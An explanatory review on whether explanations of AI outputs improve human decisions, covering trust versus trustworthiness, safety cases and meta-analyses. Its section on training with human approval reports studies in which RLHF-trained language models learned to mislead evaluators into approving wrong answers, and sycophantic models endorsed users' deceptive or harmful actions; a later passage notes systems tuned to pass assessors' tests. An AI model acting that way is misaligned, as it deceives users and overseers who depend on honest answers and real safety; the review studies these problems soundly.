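Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran experiments with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 had answered the multiple-choice questions, which covered academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o had answered the trivia questions.

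In one experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The AUC measures how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own internal probabilities, which participants didn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the explanations mostly did not convey.

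The other 179 people read explanations that differed in length and in how sure they sounded. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest versions had about nine words and no reasoning, for example "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no reasoning. But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for those without reasoning, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no real difference.

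Both scores are low partly because of the study's design. The researchers varied the expressions of confidence regardless of how sure the model was, so "I am sure" didn't indicate whether the answer was right. They also selected questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and as a result the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Current models are far more accurate on questions like these, which makes confidence in the average answer more reasonable but doesn't help readers identify the remaining errors.

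Most participants also knew little about the subjects of the multiple-choice questions. Their answers matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Unlike an expert, they mostly could not check the extra reasoning in a long explanation, but they became more confident anyway.

### Overrating one's own understanding

Research on how well people know the limits of their own knowledge suggests that users who can't follow an explanation often don't notice, so they may not be careful. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Participants then rated their understanding lower, because trying to explain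 the devices had shown them how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it to be stronger for the workings of devices than for facts or for procedures such as following a recipe.

Explanations of AI systems mostly describe how something works, and the illusion is strongest for that kind of explanation. A user who reads an explanation doesn't have to produce one, so she may never reach the point at which Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings. Hein and colleagues' experiment with the weather and sleep apps is consistent with this, because participants' sense of how well they understood an app was only weakly related to their test performance.

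Training in machine learning doesn't reliably protect people from trusting a system too much because it comes with explanations. *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports a study of 11 AI professionals at Microsoft by Harmanpreet Kaur of the University of Michigan, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft and their colleagues. The professionals used two popular tools that chart what a model has learned. The model predicted incomes from 1994 US census data, and the tasks resembled the participants' normal work.

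The charts sometimes helped people spot missing values in the data. More often, people misread the charts or trusted them too much, and some couldn't describe what the charts showed. The tools made participants more willing to deploy the model even when they sensed something was wrong, and even when the researchers had manipulated the output so that the explanations made no sense. Kaur was surprised to see people "justify oddities in the data by creating narratives that explained them". A survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion, and many respondents were willing to base deployment decisions on charts whose mathematics they admitted they did not understand.

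These results seem to conflict with Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment, in which almost all the graduate students noticed that the classifier relied on snow. A difference between the tasks may explain this. Anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf, but an odd pattern in income data could be a fault in the model or a fact about the US economy in 1994, and a clever person can invent a reason for either. People who are good at finding explanations may even be more easily misled.

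People also misjudge their own performance when a language model helps them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes two experiments, with 246 and 452 participants, in which people solved logic problems from the US law school admission test. In the smaller experiment, those with a language model scored about three points higher than the researchers' benchmark for unaided performance, but overestimated their scores by about four points. The weakest performers usually overrate themselves most, but with the model's help this difference between weak and strong performers shrank or disappeared. So even capable users may not realise when they have accepted a bad answer.

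### Training on human approval

Training on human preferences can also make language models more convincing. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on which answers people prefer. In the common method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developers train another model to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer detailed ones, the language model will learn to write at length, and their choices won't discourage errors they can't spot.

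Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured the result in their 2025 conference paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this kind of training.) They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether models' answers were correct, before and after the models were trained this way. The models answered questions about a long passage in one task and wrote computer programs in the other. The training made them better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, though nobody had set out to train a misleading model. People approved wrong answers more often after the training, by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. People with more time might have caught more of the errors, but few users spend even ten minutes checking an answer.

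People also like to be agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, including some actions that involved deception or harm to others. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, an agreeable model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They still rated its answers higher and trusted it more.

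Personal advice differs from an explanation of a prediction, and researchers can seldom mark advice about quarrels as right or wrong. But the commercial incentive is similar. A company that trains its model on users' approval will tend to get explanations that users approve of, and the experiments above suggest that these can be longer and more flattering without being more accurate.

### Explanations of right and wrong advice

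These causes might do little damage if explanations helped people in other ways. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore tested whether explanations improved people's decisions. It noted that in nearly all the earlier experiments where explanations seemed to help, the AI was much more accurate than the participants. In one, people trying to detect fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and about 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a task, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will probably improve their score, even if they can't tell when it is wrong.

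Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. Two involved judging whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set, and unassisted people in a pilot study scored 87% on beers and 85% on books. The third used 20 questions from the law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%.

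Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw one of several kinds of explanation:

- The simplest kind explained only the AI's preferred answer. For reviews, it highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the test questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences that one of the researchers had condensed from a preparation book or written in the same style.
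- Another kind also gave the case for the AI's second choice.
- An adaptive kind gave the case for the second choice only when the AI was less confident.
- For the reviews, some participants saw adaptive explanations in which one of the researchers had picked the phrases to highlight.

Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer. On the reviews, they earned another bonus if they scored above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI. They also learned after each review whether they had been right. About 100 people took part in each condition.

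People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score did better than people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, they scored 89%, against 84% for the AI and 82% for people without help. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's preferred answer scored 88%, and no kind of explanation significantly improved scores on any of the tasks.

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct. Explaining the AI's preferred answer helped people answer correctly when the AI was right, but led more of them to answer incorrectly when it was wrong on the beer reviews and the test questions. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so average accuracy hardly changed. Phrases that a researcher had picked by hand were no better in this respect. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants found the hand-picked explanations useful, against 38% for the machine's, but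 participants were not significantly more accurate with them.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw an explanation of its preferred answer did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants became more cautious because most of the AI's mistakes about books were easy to recognise. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people in the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered the test questions. If Bansal and colleagues are right, explanations are most likely to mislead people on questions where they couldn't have spotted the AI's error themselves.

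The participants were online workers, and the tasks needed no special training. Bansal and colleagues caution that doctors or other experts might respond differently.

### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong places?

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data from the law school questions and found that people lost points mostly by relying on the AI in the wrong cases, rather than by trusting it too much. They define reliance as the share of cases in which a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from her own. Reliance loss is the points she loses by doing this too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the points she loses by doing it in the wrong cases, even if she does it about the right number of times.

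Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 20 questions. The AI is right on 12 and the user is right on the other 8, so she would get all 20 right if she took the AI's answer on exactly those 12. Instead she takes it on 13 questions, which means she could get at most 19 right. The AI is right on only 9 of those 13, and she is right on 4 of the 7 where she keeps her own answer, so she gets 13 right in total. Of the seven points she loses, one comes from relying on the AI too often and six come from relying on it on the wrong questions.

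The real data look much the same. Participants relied on the AI more than was ideal, with or without explanations, but this caused only a small loss. Accepting its advice in the wrong cases caused a much larger one, and explanations did not significantly reduce either. The ideal assumes someone who works out from all the available information whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right on each question. No real user could do that, so some of the discrimination loss is probably unavoidable. Guo and colleagues report that a less generous way of estimating the ideal led to the same conclusions.

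This supports the critics' main point, since the explanations failed to help people tell good advice from bad. But it counts against trying to fix the problem with a warning that makes users more suspicious of all advice, because that would lower their reliance a little but would not reduce the larger loss.

### Why more trust is not in itself a success

Atf and Lewis combined the results of 90 studies of explainability and trust, published between 2017 and 2024 and selected from 1,305 search results. The average correlation between the two was about 0.19 or 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They call this moderate in the abstract, but the scale they use in the body of the article classes anything from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. A correlation of this size means that explainability statistically accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The results also varied between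 studies more than chance would explain, so the average may not describe any particular kind of explanation or user well.

This result only partly supports critics who say that explanations inflate trust. Explanations tend to go with more trust, but on average only a little more. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI rather than language models, whose explanations are longer and more fluent.

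The figure also can't show whether the additional trust was deserved. Most of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, which doesn't measure how good the system is. Suppose an explanation raises average trust from 60 to 70 on a 100-point scale, both for a system that is right 95% of the time and for one that is right 60% of the time. A researcher who measured only trust would report two successes, even though the explanation hadn't helped users tell which system they had. Users' trust in the better system would now be closer to its accuracy, but their trust in the worse one, which had been about right, would now be too high.

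Jacovi and colleagues propose a test in which researchers make the model worse and see whether trust falls. This would detect explanations that win unearned trust. An explanation that passed the test would sometimes reduce trust, which Atf and Lewis accept. They distinguish "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide, from "trust enforcement", which shows them selected information to get them to trust the system. They advise designers to focus on making systems trustworthy, which designers can control, rather than on users' feelings about them.

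### The harm that distrust does

Supporters of explanations reply that people often reject good advice, and that this does harm too. A doctor who ignores a correct warning about a tumour makes as serious a mistake as one who accepts a false reassurance.

There is good evidence of such rejection. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well applicants to a business school would do there. Participants could earn money by relying either on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes. One of Bansal and colleagues' participants similarly stopped following the AI's advice about books after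 it had led to two wrong answers.

Overconfidence can have the same effect. Koch describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), however, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight, which made them less accurate. Whether people begin with too much or too little trust therefore depends on who they are and on whether they have seen the system fail.

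Where people trust a good system too little, as in the experiment with fake hotel reviews, an explanation that merely persuades them can improve their decisions. But stating the AI's accuracy might improve them too and, unlike a persuasive explanation, would discourage people from following a bad system. As Bansal and colleagues point out, the organisation could also have reached the full 87% accuracy by letting the AI decide alone. Organisations usually keep a person involved because she may catch the system's mistakes, and an explanation that makes right and wrong answers equally convincing makes her less likely to catch them.

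## The view that safety-critical systems need trustworthiness, not trust

Supporters and critics of explanations both ask how an explanation affects the user's judgement. When a failure could kill someone, many safety engineers and some philosophers would first ask how safe the system is. Suppose a hospital is considering a program that recommends insulin doses. The nurses' feelings about the program don't change what a given dose does to a patient's blood sugar. On this view, the hospital should first find out how often the program recommends a dangerous dose and what would stop that dose from reaching a patient.

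### The argument in four steps

1. The harm a system causes depends on what the system does, not on what its users believe about it.
2. Designers and sellers can raise users' trust in a system without changing the system.
3. A programme that aims at trust can therefore succeed while the danger stays the same or grows.
4. The aim should therefore be a system that deserves reliance, with evidence to show that it does.

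The first step is too strong. Suppose the program recommends 10,000 doses a month, of which 20 are dangerous. If the nurses who check the recommendations catch 15 of the dangerous ones, 5 patients get a dangerous dose. If the nurses come to trust the program more, check less carefully and catch only 8, then 12 patients get one. In general, if a share *e* of *n* recommendations is dangerous and the nurses catch a share *c* of those, then *n* × *e* × (1 − *c*) dangerous doses reach patients, and the nurses' beliefs about the program affect *c*.

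Now suppose engineers halve the number of dangerous recommendations to 10, but the nurses still catch only 40% of them. Six patients get a dangerous dose, one more than before the nurses' trust rose and the engineers improved the program.

The first step is true only of systems that act without a person in between, such as airbags. With other systems, harm also depends on what people do with them, which is influenced by what people believe. Safety engineers can accept this amendment and include the nurses and their workload in their assessment. They might also prevent the program from recommending any dose above a fixed limit, which would protect patients from overdoses even when nobody was checking carefully.

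There is good evidence for the second step. In Eiband and colleagues' small study of a nutrition app, people who saw empty explanations reported more trust than people who saw none, even though the app's recommendations were the same. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, describe systems that are "trusted but not trustworthy" as a new dark pattern, designers' term for an interface that tricks people into acting against their own goals. They add that marketing can mislead whole organisations in the same way. The step can hold even if trust and trustworthiness are related. Peters and Visser hold that a system's trustworthiness influences users' trust but doesn't determine it, because trust also depends on factors such as the user's expertise, personality and culture.

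The third step follows from the other two, but it shows only that a programme can go wrong in this way. A rise in trust might also save lives, for example if the nurses had been overruling good recommendations, so the rise by itself is not evidence of safety. The step is not an objection to aiming for calibrated trust, which already requires finding out how reliable the system is.

Even if trust is a poor target, the fourth step needs the further premise that developers can make a system trustworthy and show that they have done so. This premise is disputed for machine-learning systems. If developers can't do both for a particular use, the argument supports keeping the system out of that use, however popular the system is. The step also doesn't specify who must be able to understand the evidence of trustworthiness.

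### Trust, reliance and betrayal

Philosophers distinguished trust from reliance long before hospitals used machine learning. In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), Annette Baier argued that trusting people means relying on their goodwill, which gives them the power to hurt us. We can also rely on people without trusting them. In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. They might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have betrayed them.

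Russell Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) puts more weight on interests than on goodwill. Hardin argues that one person trusts another to do something because she thinks he has reason to take her interests seriously, usually because he wants their relationship to continue. The insulin program has no goodwill and no wish to keep the hospital as a customer. If either philosopher is right, a nurse can rely on the program but can trust only people, such as its makers. Hardin also complained that many writers who claim to discuss trust are discussing trustworthiness.

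Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, develops this into a direct argument about AI. He lists five elements of trust:

- confidence that the other party will do something
- belief that it is competent to do it
- vulnerability if it doesn't
- the possibility of betrayal
- a suitable motive, which may be goodwill or a commitment to the relationship

AI can satisfy the first three, but according to Ryan it can't satisfy the others, because it has no feelings towards the user and nobody can hold it morally responsible. An owner feels disappointed rather than betrayed when a computer fails to start or a dog tears up the sofa.

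Some theorists treat trust as a well-founded prediction of what someone will do, whatever that person's motive. Ryan replies that this describes reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears the law. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but it would be odd to say that they trust him.

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp disagree. In *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to their critics, they point out that people say they trust their own car because it is well maintained and comes from a good brand, and distrust a neighbour's old car that hasn't passed a safety test in years. If trust always involves possible betrayal, and cars can't betray anyone, all these people are mistaken about their own attitudes, and that mistake needs explaining. The 2026 paper *Beyond the algorithm* summarises their alternative. To be trustworthy is to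 be strongly disposed to meet one's obligations. An artefact's obligations come from its function, which may be the one its designer intended or one it has acquired through a history of successful performance.

The four steps don't depend on which side is right, because the argument still works if someone who agrees with Ryan replaces "trust" with "confidence" throughout. Both sides would also look at much the same evidence. A car's brand, maintenance and safety tests are sensible grounds for relying on it and, if a car can be trusted, equally sensible grounds for trusting it.

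### Placing trust well

Onora O'Neill, a philosopher who has written about trust in public life, agrees that more trust is the wrong aim. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she called that aim "misconceived". She had argued in her Reith Lectures, *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), that people should try to place trust with good judgement, and that they need trust only where they lack guarantees or proof.

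O'Neill's speech on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, given in 2009 after the banking crisis, explains why surveys of trust are little help. In a 2007 UK poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. These figures describe attitudes to whole professions, but a patient has to judge a particular doctor, usually on a particular matter, and may have good reason to think that doctor is careless. Other people's trust is poor evidence for that judgment, as the professionals who entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff discovered. Distrust can be just as misplaced. O'Neill mentions parents who exposed their children to measles because they wrongly thought the MMR vaccine was more dangerous than the disease.

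She also explains why trustworthiness is harder to measure than trust. Anyone can ask people about their attitudes, but untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to succeed. The seller of a machine-learning system may likewise have reason to hide its faults, and some faults appear only in unusual cases that nobody has tested.

O'Neill therefore supports the third step of the argument, but she would also want users to be able to tell that the system is trustworthy. She thinks an audit is worth having only if it shows whether somebody deserves trust, ideally in a way that people who are not auditors can understand.

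### The dispute over "trustworthy AI"

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI made "trustworthy AI" a standard phrase in policy with its 2019 ethics guidelines. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) summarises the group's definition of trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. To be ethical, AI must respect human autonomy, prevent harm, be fair and be explainable. To be robust, it must be well engineered and suit the setting where people use it.

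Ryan accepts that people can trust the designers of AI and the organisations that use it, but he objects that the group also wanted people to trust the technology itself. He thinks this treats a machine as a person and makes it easier for companies to escape blame. If a fault in a self-driving car's software causes a crash, the manufacturer shouldn't be able to say that the car made its own decision. The group asked for mechanisms to ensure responsibility and accountability, so Ryan's complaint is that its choice of words works against its own recommendations.

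Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who was a member of the group, was harsher. In a 2019 newspaper article, he called the idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, arguing that only human beings can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also called it a marketing story industry had invented to reassure future customers. The conceptual complaint is close to Ryan's. Someone who is happy to speak of trusting a car could still agree with the complaint about marketing.

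Some writers keep the phrase "trustworthy AI" but use it in a weaker sense. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a paper on a decision tool for use during childbirth, accepts that only moral agents can be trustworthy in the full sense, but it treats everyday talk of trustworthy technology as referring indirectly to the people and processes behind it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly calls such talk a metaphor. *Trust in Medical AI* proposes two kinds of trust, one between people and one between people and AI, which share a core of reliance, risk and adherence to ethical principles.

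Computer scientists have their own, older usage of "trustworthy", which doesn't involve goodwill or betrayal. Urquhart and colleagues quote Brian Randell, who calls a computer system trustworthy if people can justifiably rely on the service it delivers. The four steps require roughly the same thing, so an engineer can call a braking system trustworthy without making the mistake that Ryan and Metzinger describe.

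The ambiguity of "trustworthy" can still do harm. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, a study of how people who deal with robots think about trust, distinguishes three uses of the word. It can mean that a technology works well enough to deserve trust, that a human operator is morally responsible, or that something wins users' trust by calming public fears or displaying corporate goodwill. A company that has achieved only the third can advertise "trustworthy AI" to customers who think the phrase means the technology works well enough to deserve their trust.

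According to Urquhart and colleagues, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act treated trustworthiness as managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and put legal duties on the companies that supply high-risk systems. An inspector can check whether a company has tested its system and kept the required records without deciding whether a machine can betray someone's trust.

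### What safety engineers count as evidence

Safety engineers begin by listing hazards, the ways a system could contribute to harm. The insulin program might calculate a dose from an old blood-sugar reading, or from a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms. For each hazard, the engineers set a requirement, such as that the program must not recommend a dose if the reading is too old. They then collect evidence from analysis and tests that the program meets each requirement, and present it in a safety case, which regulators or other assessors examine before anyone uses the program on patients.

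A survey in which 95% of nurses said they trusted the program would be evidence about the nurses' attitudes, but it would not show that the engineers had controlled either hazard. Such high trust could be a bad sign if the safety case relied on the nurses to check each dose.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, describe how machine learning makes this work harder. Developers of conventional safety-critical software define requirements, refine them at each stage and verify that the finished system meets them. In regulated industries, formal standards specify what they must do. Developers of machine-learning systems train a model, measure its performance and adjust it until the results are good enough. At the time, existing standards gave these developers no basis for assurance, the engineers' term for justified confidence in a system.

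The developers must also decide which errors to tolerate. For a self-driving car, they may accept many false detections of pedestrians to miss fewer real ones. A passenger might trust the car less because it keeps braking for pictures of people on the sides of buses, even though this tradeoff makes it less likely to hit anyone.

### Who still needs explanations

Engineers who take this view can still use explanations. McDermid and colleagues think explanations can form part of the evidence for a system's safety, and that they may become more important because machine-learning systems are unlikely ever to be tested as rigorously as conventional software. They ask who needs an explanation, when, and for what purpose. An explanation may cover the whole model or a single output. They offer their scheme, simplified below, as an illustration and not a complete list.

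| Who | When | Purpose | What needs explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Before the system enters use | Confidence, compliance with rules | The data and the whole model |
| Company that supplies the system | Before the system enters use | Confidence, compliance, improvement | The data and the whole model |
| Accident investigator | After an incident | Clarity, compliance, improvement | The data, the whole model and the outputs involved |
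| Expert user, such as a doctor | At the time of the decision | Confidence, control, challenge | The data, the whole model and the output |
| Ordinary user, such as a driver | At the time of the decision | Consent, control, challenge | The output |
| Person whom the output affects | At the time of the decision | Challenge | The data and output in her own case |

Regulators, suppliers and investigators use explanations to find out whether a system is safe or why it failed. Unlike drivers, they usually have time, training and access to other evidence. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations would be useful to drivers while a self-driving car is moving, though they might have value in theory. They suggest that a manufacturer could reasonably choose a more powerful model that drivers can't follow, provided investigators can still analyse it after an accident.

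Gilpin and colleagues show how much people's needs for explanation differ with the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its sensor data. The passenger may only need to know that the car hit the wall to save someone's life, an explanation that would be almost useless to the developer. A court wants to know which rules led to the decision and who has to pay for the wall.

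McDermid and colleagues also give a medical example, comparing two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The networks were trained on 1,839 hospital admissions and were 86.5% and 87.1% accurate on 231 others. They then used DeepLIFT, a method that estimates how much each piece of information contributes to a network's output. The slightly less accurate network gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity, and more weight to things a doctor would normally consider, such as how deeply the patient was breathing. The other gave more weight to age and gender.

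A regulator who saw only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to prefer either network. With the explanations, she could decide what to ask about the networks, but she couldn't answer those questions. McDermid and colleagues warn that a model that ignores gender can still be biased, and that ignoring it may make the bias worse. A model that reasons more like a doctor isn't necessarily safer either. To find out, someone would have to test both networks on the patients for whom they might fail.

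Explanations of this kind also can't justify a system. They can show that a network gives weight to a patient's age, but not whether it should. McDermid and colleagues think people have to answer that question, because people chose the data, decided which errors to tolerate and approved the result. They agree with Ryan on this, although they are discussing assurance and he is discussing the meaning of trust.

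### A safe system that nobody uses

Critics of the view object that a trustworthy system cannot save anyone if people refuse to use it. Duenser and Douglas argue that focusing on trustworthiness alone is not enough because users still have to trust the system.

Getting users to follow a reliable system more often can matter more than a technical improvement. Suppose 100 patients a year develop sepsis in a hospital. Doctors working alone recognise 70 cases in time, and would recognise 90 if they always followed a well-tested warning system. If they follow it for only half of the patients, they recognise about 80. Better engineering might raise the 90 to 92, but doctors who still followed the system for half of the patients would recognise only about one more case. If they followed the original system for three quarters of the patients, they would recognise about five more.

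Defenders of the view can accept all this, because the four steps allow a hospital to encourage trust in a system once it has good evidence that the system is safe. The evidence should come first, because encouraging trust would harm patients if the system made doctors worse at recognising sepsis.

The objection also applies only where people can decline to use a system. Anti-lock brakes work whatever the driver thinks of them. Doctors, however, can ignore a warning system, and if they do, the hospital should find out why. They may be prejudiced against computers, or they may have noticed that most of the warnings are false.

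### How users can recognise a system that deserves reliance

Evidence that only engineers can read doesn't help a nurse or a patient decide what to rely on. O'Neill makes a similar complaint about medicine, where patients sign long consent forms they can't understand. The signature protects the hospital from legal claims, but the patient might trust her doctor more if he gave her a simpler, honest account of the treatment. O'Neill also rejects giving professionals a serious audit and everyone else public relations.

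One reply is that people often judge things they don't understand by indirect evidence. O'Neill's example is a shopper who knows little about computers but can judge the specification, brand and guarantee. The equivalent for the insulin program would be a short statement of who tested it, on which patients, how often it was wrong and when not to use it. This is an explanation in the broad sense, but it describes the system's record and limits instead of its reasons for a particular dose. Peters and Visser report similar suggestions from research on robots, such as showing users examples of past failures to reduce excessive trust.

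Simple evidence can mislead too. O'Neill points out that league tables of schools' exam results are easy to read only because they assume a good mark means the same in every subject. In a note to *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), she says consumer rankings can help people place trust only if the respondents are representative and the product is standardised. Many AI products fail the second condition because their makers keep changing them, so last year's ratings may describe a system that no longer exists.

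The reply works best when a person has to choose a system or decide whether to let it act by itself. It works less well when the system gives advice and she has to accept or reject each answer, because a good overall record doesn't show which answers are wrong. Supporters of the view then have to make the system safe enough to act without her judgement, add another safeguard, or show that she can spot the dangerous cases.

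### Trust in assessors and institutions

If users rely on a system because an assessor has approved it, they have to trust the assessor. O'Neill argued in her Reith Lectures that every such arrangement depends on trust in the end. Auditors check accounts and the police investigate crimes, but someone has to ask whether the auditors and the police are trustworthy. On this objection, the slogan "trustworthiness, not trust" is misleading, because the engineers' method replaces trust in the system with trust in other people.

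Defenders should concede the point, but they can argue that moving trust to assessors is often an improvement. An assessor can examine test data that a patient will never see, and a regulator or court can punish an assessor who lies. Ryan has a further reason to welcome the move, because assessors are people with duties, whom others can properly trust and blame. Duenser and Douglas call trust that rests on formal procedures "procedural trust", and say that it can develop when both sides accept the procedures as legitimate. They add that controls can also make people look less trustworthy, because their good behaviour may seem like mere compliance.

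Hardin thought most citizens know too little about the people who run their governments to trust them in his sense. Most patients probably know too little about the engineers who certify medical software to trust them in that sense either. Citizens and patients can still have confidence in an institution because of its record, but that record has to be public and reasonably easy to check.

O'Neill also warns that more checking doesn't always make people more trustworthy. If the government judges teachers by exam results, they may choose easier exams, and hospitals whose funding depends on waiting lists may treat the quickest cases first. Similarly, an AI developer could tune a system to pass the assessor's tests without making it safer in use. O'Neill recommends that the people who judge an institution's work be independent and have enough time and knowledge to assess the evidence.

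Urquhart and colleagues explain that the 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required some suppliers of high-risk systems to get approval from an outside body designated by a member state, while letting others assess themselves. A customer of a supplier that assesses itself has to trust that supplier about both the system and the evidence for its safety.

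## Do explanations improve decisions beyond the system's advice alone?

Researchers can tell whether explanations improve users' decisions or merely persuade them only by comparing people who see a system's advice and an explanation with people who see the same advice alone. Some experiments instead compare against people who had no help, which can make a useless explanation look valuable when the advice itself produced the improvement.

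Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 70 of 100 patients correctly. Doctors who see a program's answers get 80 right, and so do doctors who see the answers with explanations. The explanations add nothing to the gain from the answers, but a researcher who tested only the first and last groups would report that explainable AI had raised accuracy by ten points.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments score people in different ways, researchers usually convert each result to a standardised mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a standardised mean difference of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

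Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI), three times as many as the only earlier meta-analysis he found on the question. All of them studied classification tasks, in which people choose between set options. Participants judged, for example, whether a borrower would repay a loan or whether a meal contained more than a certain share of fat. Haag left out experiments in which the same person tried several kinds of support, because what they learned with one could affect their score with the next.

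Advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but by only 0.09 compared with advice alone (0.01 to 0.16). A randomly chosen person who saw advice with an explanation would outscore a randomly chosen person who had no help about 64% of the time, and one who saw advice alone about 53% of the time.

Even the smaller figure may be too high. Haag rated each study with a standard checklist for randomised trials. Common problems were that researchers did not describe how they had assigned people to groups, or that they dropped participants after assigning them. In studies at low risk of bias, explanations improved on advice alone by 0.05, which was not statistically significant. In studies at high risk, they improved on it by 0.28. Only four studies were at high risk, so they may have differed from the others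 in more than quality. But when Haag left them out, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

For the studies that raised some concerns about bias, the article reports a significant effect of 0.11, but the interval it gives includes zero, so either the interval or the claim of significance must be wrong. This doesn't affect the main result. For the studies at low risk of bias, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so explanations may on average have had no effect or a small one, but probably not a large one.

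Haag also compared three kinds of explanation with advice alone. Lists of influential features had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02. Only the first figure was significantly different from zero, but the estimates for the other two were much less precise and the three did not differ significantly from one another, so these results don't show that designers should prefer feature lists. He thinks the fit between the explanation and the task matters more than the kind of explanation, which is plausible, although he didn't test it. For example, a counterfactual may help someone exploring how a system behaves but only slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly.

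The earlier meta-analysis reached a similar result with much less data. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found only nine suitable articles.

| Advice with explanations, compared with | No help | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 9 articles | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
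| Haag, 27 articles | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The two analyses share some experiments, so they are not independent. They also differ in that Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation, while Haag counted it as part of the advice. The results are so similar that this choice probably made little difference to the average.

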